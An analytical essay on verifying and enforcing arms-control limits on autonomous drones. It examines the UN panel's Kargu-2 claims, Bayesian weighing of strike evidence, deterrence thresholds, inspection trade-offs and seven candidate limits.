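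During the Cold War, the United States learned a lot about Soviet missiles from the data they radioed to the ground during tests. SALT II barred both sides from encrypting this data when doing so would impede verification. A test drone doesn't have to broadcast anything, since engineers can read its memory after it lands.

Exercises may reveal more than weapons tests about how an army intends to fight, because they involve whole units. Observers could compare the number of drones in the air with the number of control vehicles and aerials on the ground to judge whether people are controlling the drones. But an army that expected observers could put people at dummy consoles. Even a perfectly observed test shows only what a weapon can do, and if the agreement restricts only the use of autonomous weapons in war, the test may not break it.

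### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. In 2021 it became famous as possibly the first AI weapon to hunt people on its own. The story came from a few lines in a 548-page report by the same UN panel. Those lines describe an offensive near Tripoli, begun in March 2020, by forces of Libya's UN-recognised government against troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

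The panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. It added that these systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

The passage describes a group of weapons that attacked and what some of them could do. The word "or" leaves open which weapon made which attack. A drone that can attack without a link to its operator may still have one, so the passage doesn't establish that any Kargu-2 selected its own target. It also doesn't state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone.

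A later phrase in the panel's text, "significant casualties", caused some confusion. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an otherwise careful article from The Verge that applies it to Haftar's forces. But the panel's preceding sentence ends with the Pantsir, an air-defence system, so the phrase most naturally refers to those systems rather than to people killed by drones.

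The claim is also poorly sourced. Aviation Week's *UN* reported that a footnote attributed it to a single confidential source, but the footnote follows a different sentence, about a Turkish system that jammed the drones of Haftar's forces. For the Kargu-2, the panel cites only an infographic about the weapon. The jamming was directed at the other side's drones, so it is no reason to think that the Kargu-2 had lost its link.

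News reports filled some of these gaps. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by saying that a drone able to select and engage targets on its own had attacked soldiers. It added "if confirmed" and said it was unclear whether anyone had died, but described the panel as implying that soldiers probably had. WRVO (2021), an American public radio station, reported that according to the panel such a weapon had been used in war for the first time, but that the panel did not explicitly say it had killed anyone. Both outlets included caveats, but the headline and opening lines, which more people read, presented a weapon that could attack on its own as one that had done so.

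Turkey denied the story. Ismail Demir, then head of its defence industry agency, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, but conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told reporters that the weapon depended on an operator pressing a button, according to EurAsian Times.

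The denials don't settle the matter. Demir described Turkish procedures, but the panel attributed the offensive to Libyan government forces with Turkish advisers, and his account doesn't establish who was at the controls. The button Güleryüz described could either launch a drone that then finds its own target or approve each attack. STM had also advertised that the Kargu-2 used on-board machine learning against vehicles and people.

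In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn said that the weapon could attack people autonomously but that he didn't know whether anybody had used it that way. He read the panel's report as strongly implying autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, and pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles had been firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to blame any death on one weapon. McDonald's more cautious reading seems better. A readable log from a recovered drone or a recording of the control link during an attack might have settled the question, but neither has become public.

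The panel was far more careful about ships. It drew up twelve indicators of arms smuggling, such as a false destination or a tracking transponder that had stopped transmitting, and reported a violation only when it found several of them. The cargo ship *Bana* left Turkey in January 2020, supposedly for Tunisia, and its transponder was off for more than 62 hours. The panel obtained a receipt for fuel delivered to the ship in Tripoli, testimony from three crew members, and photographs of howitzers on board. The howitzers ruled out an innocent detour, which could otherwise have explained the transponder gap and the fuel receipt.

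### Combining the evidence

An investigator of a drone strike will rarely have evidence as clear as a photograph of howitzers, so she has to combine weaker signs. The usual method gives each sign a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the sign appears when the suspicion is true than when it is false. A sign with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. She converts her starting probability into odds, then multiplies the odds by the ratio for each sign.

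Suppose that before looking at the evidence, an investigator thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that an autonomous weapon carried out a strike. She then learns that the drone turned faster than a pilot could react, that its wreckage contains an AI computer, and that it had no radio link in its last minute. All the numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

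| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | | 1 to 9 | 10 percent |
| Fast turn | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25 percent |
| AI computer | 2 | 6 to 9 | 40 percent |
| No radio link | 4 | 24 to 9 | 73 percent |

Three fairly weak signs have turned an unlikely suspicion into a probable one. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If that were 1 percent, the same evidence would raise it to only about 20 percent.

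Multiplying the ratios also requires that, once we know whether the weapon was autonomous, seeing one sign doesn't change how likely the others are. That isn't true here, because a drone with terminal guidance turns quickly, carries an AI computer and can fly its last minute without a link. If a drone that isn't autonomous turns quickly, it probably has terminal guidance, so we should expect the other two signs as well.

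To see how large the error can be, suppose that autonomous weapons carry out 100 of 1,000 strikes, drones with terminal guidance carry out 180, and drones that a pilot steers all the way carry out 720. Every strike of the first two kinds shows all three signs. Some of the piloted strikes also show a sign by chance, for example when the pilot happens to begin a turn just before the truck appears.

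| Kind of strike | Total | Fast turn | AI computer | No radio link | All three signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Terminal guidance | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Piloted throughout | 720 | 120 | 270 | 45 | About 3 |

Each sign has the same likelihood ratio as before. For example, a fast turn appears in all the autonomous strikes and in 300 of the other 900, which gives a ratio of 3. But 283 strikes show all three signs, and only 100 of those are autonomous, so the probability that such a strike was autonomous is 35 percent, not 73. The three signs are good at ruling out a drone with a pilot but useless for telling an autonomous weapon from terminal guidance.

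The real figure could be even lower. According to Meduza, armies had until recently used machine vision on a large scale only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. If this terminal guidance were ten times as common as autonomous attack, at most one in eleven strikes with all three signs would be autonomous.

More signs that terminal guidance could also explain, such as a second AI chip or a longer radio silence, would leave the probability of autonomy at roughly 35 percent. The investigator needs evidence that terminal guidance rarely produces, such as an attack on a truck that arrived after the link had failed. Suppose she can establish this in half of the autonomous strikes, and tracking errors produce the same thing in one in fifty of the others. Of the 283 strikes, about 50 autonomous ones and 4 others would then show all four signs, and the probability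 would rise to 93 percent.

About one accusation in fifteen would still be wrong. Even that accuracy would require her to know when the truck arrived and when the drone lost its link, so a roadside camera and a record of the jamming could help her more than another recovered chip.

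## When a reciprocal limit can hold, and which limits are easiest to check

A state may be able to deter a rival from breaking a limit even if it can never be certain that a violation occurred. The rival can't be sure of getting away with cheating either, and if it is caught, it loses the other side's restraint. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that states generally rely on this kind of reciprocity to enforce arms control. How well it works depends on how much a state gains by cheating, how much the limit is worth and how soon the other side responds.

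### How likely detection has to be

Suppose two states have promised not to let weapons select their own targets. In each period, which could be a month, a state receives R if both keep the promise and P if neither does. A state that cheats while the other keeps the promise receives T. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P, so each state would most like to cheat alone but prefers mutual restraint to mutual cheating. A payoff in the next period counts d times as much as the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1.

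A state that cheats once gains T − R immediately. With probability q the other side detects this and gives up the limit for good, starting in the next period. The cheat then loses R − P in every later period, and those losses together are worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

Solving for q gives the lowest detection rate that deters cheating:

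q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / [d(R − P)]

Planning to cheat repeatedly doesn't change the threshold, because a state that got away with it last month faces the same choice this month.

Let R be 3, P be 1 and d be 0.9. Losing the other side's restraint then lowers a side's payoff by 2 per period, a loss with a present value of 18. If T is 5, a side gains 2 by cheating, so the limit can hold if at least 2/18, or 11 percent, of violations are detected. If T is 12, the gain is 9 and the threshold rises to 50 percent. If T is 25, the gain is 22, which is more than 18, so the limit fails even if every violation is detected.

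The result assumes that both states know the payoffs, that the other side does respond, and that its response takes one period. It also assumes that both states are fairly patient. With d at 0.5, detection would have to be certain to deter cheating even at the mild temptation of T = 5. A government that expects to lose a war next month may give the future even less weight.

Ending the limit for good is a harsh punishment, so states might prefer to suspend it for a while. A five-period suspension would raise the threshold for T = 5 from 11 to 27 percent, and nothing would deter a state with T = 12.

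Both sides must also prefer mutual restraint to an unrestricted race. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the status quo. In the game, a state that expected to win an unrestricted race would have a P at least as high as its R, so the threat to resume the race wouldn't deter it. But rivals with opposing aims can share an interest in avoiding some costs and accidents, and an analysis in War on the Rocks found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* pointed out that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle, and saw little sign that they were.

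### What false alarms do to the threshold

A state that intends to keep a limit may also lose the other side's restraint by breaking the limit accidentally. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation. Then one night German bombers hit central London by mistake and, as CNAS recounts, Britain responded in kind.

Let a be the chance per period that a false alarm ends the limit although both sides have complied. The threshold becomes:

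q ≥ a + [1 − d(1 − a)](T − R) / [d(R − P)]

Here q is the chance of an alarm in a period when a state cheats. False alarms raise the threshold because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply, and because a limit that may soon collapse is less worth keeping.

| Chance of a false alarm per period | Threshold for T = 5 | Threshold for T = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11 percent | 50 percent |
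| 1 percent | 13 percent | 56 percent |
| 5 percent | 21 percent | 78 percent |
| 10 percent | 31 percent | No rate suffices |

An observer can reduce false alarms by demanding more evidence, but will then miss more violations. Suppose an army that obeys the limit makes 180 strikes a month with terminal guidance. In one strike in fifty, the tracker mistakenly jumps to a vehicle that arrived after the link failed, so the weapon appears to have selected its own target. The army will average 3.6 such strikes a month. If its rival treated a single one as a breach, the chance of a false alarm in any given month would be 97 percent.

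If the rival waited until it had counted ten, the chance would fall below 1 percent. But suppose the army also made ten truly autonomous strikes a month, and half of them showed the same sign. The rival would then reach ten in only about one month in three. That is enough to deter a state with T = 5, but not one with T = 12. An army that made a hundred autonomous strikes a month would almost certainly be caught. So a limit checked this way could prevent large-scale cheating while tolerating some on a small scale, if the rival can see the strikes.

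### Breakout

Small-scale cheating may not matter much militarily. Breakout, the sudden conversion of permitted weapons into forbidden ones, is more dangerous because it can make T very large. Ten drones that select their own targets might destroy a few trucks, but ten thousand converted in one night might open a gap in the front line if the other side has set up its jammers to defeat piloted drones.

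The total gain from cheating also depends on how long the cheat keeps its advantage. Suppose detection is certain, but the other side needs k periods to respond. Cheating leaves a state no better off if (T − R)(1 − d^k) is no larger than d^k(R − P). With the same numbers as before, a state with T = 5 is deterred even if the response takes six periods. With T = 12, the other side has to respond after one period. An army that needs half a year to test its own autonomous drones could therefore deter cheating that brings a small advantage but not a large one, even with perfect intelligence.

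The threat can also fail if the breakout succeeds. The formula assumes that the victim can restore the balance, so that the cheat's payoff falls back to P. If the first night's attacks destroy most of the victim's drones, the cheat may be better off than it was under the limit, and the victim's threat to resume autonomous attacks does little to deter it.

Each side could protect itself by storing tested software, ready to load if the other cheats. This would make its threat more believable, but it would also let both sides break out quickly. Slowing conversion is safer. A trigger lock, for example, lowers T because technicians can't rewire every drone before the first night.

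### When inspection reveals too much

If detection is too weak, the obvious remedy is to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing to arm less. Scholars usually explain their failure to agree by fear of secret cheating, but a state can remove that fear by opening its bases to inspection.

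In their model, one state may arm and the other watches it. The state that may arm can stay closed, leaving the other to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to monitoring. A deal requires monitoring that reveals enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the watching state would do better by using the information to attack or to build better weapons. If monitoring that reveals enough always reveals too much, no level of openness allows a deal, and both states go on arming. An extension of the model by Coe and Vaynman gives the same main results when both sides can arm.

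In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. In the simpler game, even certain detection fails to sustain a deal when T = 25. The results differ because the monitoring state in Coe and Vaynman's model can reward compliance with a better settlement of the underlying dispute, and it can react before one short period of arming has achieved much. In the simpler game, the reward for compliance is fixed at 3 and cheating goes unanswered for a whole period.

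Arms control between the world wars offers some support for the argument. The great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain didn't want inspectors to see how few weapons it had in stock. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have given France reason to doubt British promises of protection.

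Iraq's case was worse. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have helped it overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that he had something to hide.

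The same tension affects AI weapons, because their owners have good reason to hide both the software and the records of attacks. That information is most useful to an enemy during a war, which is also when the limit most needs checking.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect and report only whether a state complied. An international body that holds the codes for sealed records would suit this role, although Iraq's experience shows why a state might not trust one. They also expect open societies to find such deals easier, because outsiders can learn more about those societies without inspections. This creates an imbalance between the United States and China, because Beijing can follow the Pentagon's disputes with its AI suppliers in court rulings and newspapers, while Washington can read much less about the Chinese army's disputes with its own suppliers.

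Inspectors have overcome this problem before. In talks on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet negotiators first discussed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American officials decided they couldn't accept their own proposal. The final treaty used narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the strongest widely used systems for checking nuclear agreements have had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors did. The paper cites this record as a reason for qualified optimism about verifying limits on AI that needs a lot of computing power, but a drone's recognition model needs very little.

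### Why drones are a hard case

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two properties of a technology to try to predict whether states can limit it. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when uses are hard to distinguish, but a close look exposes many other secrets if the technology is widely used.

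| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits possible with satellites or restricted inspections, as with warships |
| Hard to distinguish | Limits possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear fuel | "Dead zone", as with drones since 2006 |

They applied this to 24 military technologies. Five fell into the dead zone at some point. Of those, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They left AI out of the data because it isn't a weapon by itself, but they expect it to fall into the dead zone too.

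The theory doesn't quite fit a limit on autonomous attacks. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an observer can tell a military drone from a civilian one. Under this limit, both drones may be military, and the observer has to tell which one waits for a person's approval before attacking. That is even harder, because a missile under the wing shows that a drone is armed but not whether it needs approval to attack.

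It can also become easier or harder to tell two systems apart. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. The Soviet Union made those changes for its own reasons, but states could also agree to make permitted and forbidden drones look different.

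Where that isn't possible, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what a state does instead of what it can do. But the other side can then respond only after the damage is done. Autonomous weapons add a problem that Vaynman and Volpe don't discuss, which is that the behaviour includes who or what selected the target, and the damage doesn't show this. Limiting behaviour therefore helps only if the rule covers something outsiders can observe.

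### Bans that hold without inspectors

Some bans have lasted without formal verification, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body and cause larger wounds, and the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. CNAS compared such successes with failures and found that the weapon's military value mattered most. Armies gave up little by accepting the laser ban, because they may still use "dazzlers" that blind an enemy temporarily.

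Fear of reprisal can restrain the use of a weapon even without a treaty. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers caught with it. Legal status seems to make little difference. Germany used gas widely in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with gas.

A ban on autonomous attacks would meet a few of these conditions. It could still allow terminal guidance, much as the laser ban allowed dazzlers, so armies would keep much of the benefit. Either side could respond to a breach in kind. Many people also find it repugnant for a machine to choose whom to kill, and similar revulsion has helped other bans.

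The military value is much higher, however, because no permitted weapon fully replaces a drone that can search for targets under jamming. Without autonomous search, a force may be unable to hit moving targets deep behind the front, beyond the reach of optical fibre.

The line between what is allowed and what is forbidden is also less clear. Complete bans have done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Early in the twentieth century, states tried to restrict which ships submarines could sink and which places aircraft could bomb, but those limits collapsed in wartime. A rule that lets a drone find and follow a truck but requires a person to select it as a target is more like those limits than like a complete ban on gas. Complicated rules have survived between two parties in peacetime, as American and Soviet missile treaties did, but a rule on drones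 would have to hold during war.

The physical evidence a weapon leaves on its victims may matter even more. CNAS argues that states need some means of observing compliance, though not necessarily a formal one. Wounds provide this for bans on certain bullets and lasers. A surgeon who removes a flattened bullet has evidence of what kind it was, and an eye doctor can examine soldiers with burned retinas, so the injured side needs no inspectors. Wounds don't provide it for a ban on autonomous attacks, because a man killed by a drone has the same wounds whether an operator or software chose him.

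CNAS also advises that early bans on new technology should refer to what a weapon is meant to do, since technical details will change. This works for a laser designed to blind, which has few other uses, but works poorly for software whose purpose depends on a setting.

### Seven possible limits

The table compares seven limits that two rivals might consider. The ratings are rough judgements, and the details of each rule could change them.

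| Limit | What a breach would look like | Ease of checking | Military cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of nuclear use | Probably nothing before a launch | Very hard | Low |
| No autonomous "major military actions" | A large operation with no person involved | Hard | Very low |
| A human decision for every attack | An ordinary attack | Hard without the owner's records | High under jamming |
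| No autonomous attacks on people | A person killed by an ordinary-looking drone | Hard, easier with captured software | Moderate |
| Limits on area or duration | A strike outside the zone, or a flight that lasts too long | Fairly easy if the rule covers all drones of a type | Moderate |
| Caps on numbers | More drones than the ceiling allows | Fairly easy for large drones, very hard for small ones | Depends on the ceiling |
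| No armed uncrewed vehicles | A drone with a weapon | Easiest | Very high |

A commitment to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control is almost impossible to check, since no government will show a rival how it orders a launch. The commitment may hold anyway, because leaders have their own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. A state might still be tempted to build an automatic launch system if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders. But such a system deters an attack only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that built one for deterrence would have a reason to reveal it.

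The bar on autonomous "major military actions" is easy for a state to accept for a different reason. If a commander's order for the whole operation is enough, the state gives up almost nothing. The other side could easily see the operation but would have almost nothing to check. Defining "major" as, say, more than a hundred drones in an hour would help with counting, but the parties would still have to agree on what the person must do.

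A human decision for every attack is the limit that best matches the moral objection to autonomous weapons, but it is among the hardest to check because a breach looks like compliance. It also hampers an army most when jamming is heaviest, which is when the army is most tempted to break it. Of the seven limits, this is the one likely to have a high detection threshold and a low actual chance of detection.

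Barring autonomous attacks on people would leave armies free to use weapons like the Harpy against radars, or ship defences against missiles. They would give up less than under a ban on all autonomous attacks. But most vehicles have people inside, so the rule would have to concern what the weapon aims at, not who dies. It would be suspicious if a captured drone's software could recognise people, but the software might need to do so to avoid them. An investigator would therefore have to find out what the drone does after it recognises someone.

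Limits on area and duration look more promising because an opponent can record where a weapon hits and can sometimes use radar to time its flight. If the limits applied only to autonomous weapons, though, the owner of a drone that strayed could claim that a pilot was flying it. The limits should therefore cover every drone of a given type, whether a human or software selects the target.

Suppose the rivals agreed that no loitering munition may stay in the air for more than 40 minutes. At 100 kilometres an hour, it could travel at most about 67 kilometres. Inspectors could check the battery or fuel tank without reading any code, and so could enemy engineers with a captured drone. The rule would forbid the Harpy, which can circle for hours. To cheat, an owner would have to fit larger batteries one drone at a time, which would make a sudden breakout harder. The rule would shorten the time in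 which the facts can change after launch, though it wouldn't put a person in charge of any attack. Armies would also lose long flights under human control.

Caps on numbers work best for large drones, which satellites can count. A cap also tolerates more error than a ban. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to zero. Similarly, if each side may have 300 large armed drones, hiding 30 more adds only a tenth to one side's force, but the same 30 could be decisive if both sides are supposed to have none. Small drones are harder to cap because a country that builds millions a year can hide thousands in a few warehouses. A cap on autonomous drones alone would still require someone to decide which drones count as autonomous.

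A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles is the easiest to check because one captured drone with a warhead would prove a breach, whatever its software does. But Altmann acknowledges that such a ban comes too late. Ukraine and Russia now depend on these weapons, and neither could give them up without losing ground. A treaty would also need to distinguish one-way attack drones from cruise missiles, which are uncrewed too.

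Limits that are easier to check usually require militaries to give up more capability. A breach is visible only if the rule forbids something physical, and such a rule also forbids many weapons that people control. A limit on endurance seems the best compromise for loitering munitions, and a cap seems best for large armed drones. Both would leave some autonomous attacks legal, which will disappoint anyone who wants human control over every attack.

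### The case for starting with confidence-building measures

Even these compromises require negotiation, and AI changes faster than diplomats usually work. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still deciding how to use the technology. They see confidence-building measures as a way to reduce risk in the meantime. Péczeli (2024), writing in *The Washington Quarterly*, similarly argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies without limiting their development.

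Both sides seem to have some interest. Lonergan reports that Scott Bessent described the aim of the proposed American–Chinese dialogue as "moving from opaque to more transparency". She also quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of miscalculation and escalation from military AI.

A channel for reporting incidents could make a later limit easier to keep. If one side's drone hits an unintended target, that side can explain before the other gives up its restraint. In the game, cutting false alarms from 5 percent to 1 percent per period lowers the threshold for T = 12 from 78 to 56 percent. But a state that cheats can use the same channel to explain away a real breach. An explanation is more credible if it comes with something the other side can check, such as the sealed record of that attack.

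Exchanging basic data would help too. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, states gave each other photographs of their weapon types, along with the weight and gun calibre of tanks. Altmann proposes a similar exchange for remotely operated weapons that would also include their size. If the data also covered endurance and numbers, both sides would know how they compared before they negotiated a limit on either. They could also test seals and recording devices on a few drones and find out how often honest crews produce suspicious records.

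Campaigners have a reasonable objection to this gradual approach. After the Geneva conference in November 2026, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that delaying a binding agreement puts civilians at risk, as Løvold reports. Armies are adopting these weapons now, and each year of use makes them harder to give up. Governments could also point to a hotline as proof of action while they avoid any limit.

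The objection is strongest against measures that do not help bring about a limit, such as a hotline by itself. But a yearly exchange of photographs, numbers and flight times for large armed drones would supply much of the information a cap requires. Neither side would have to reveal any software, and each could compare the other's figures with its own satellite pictures before promising anything.
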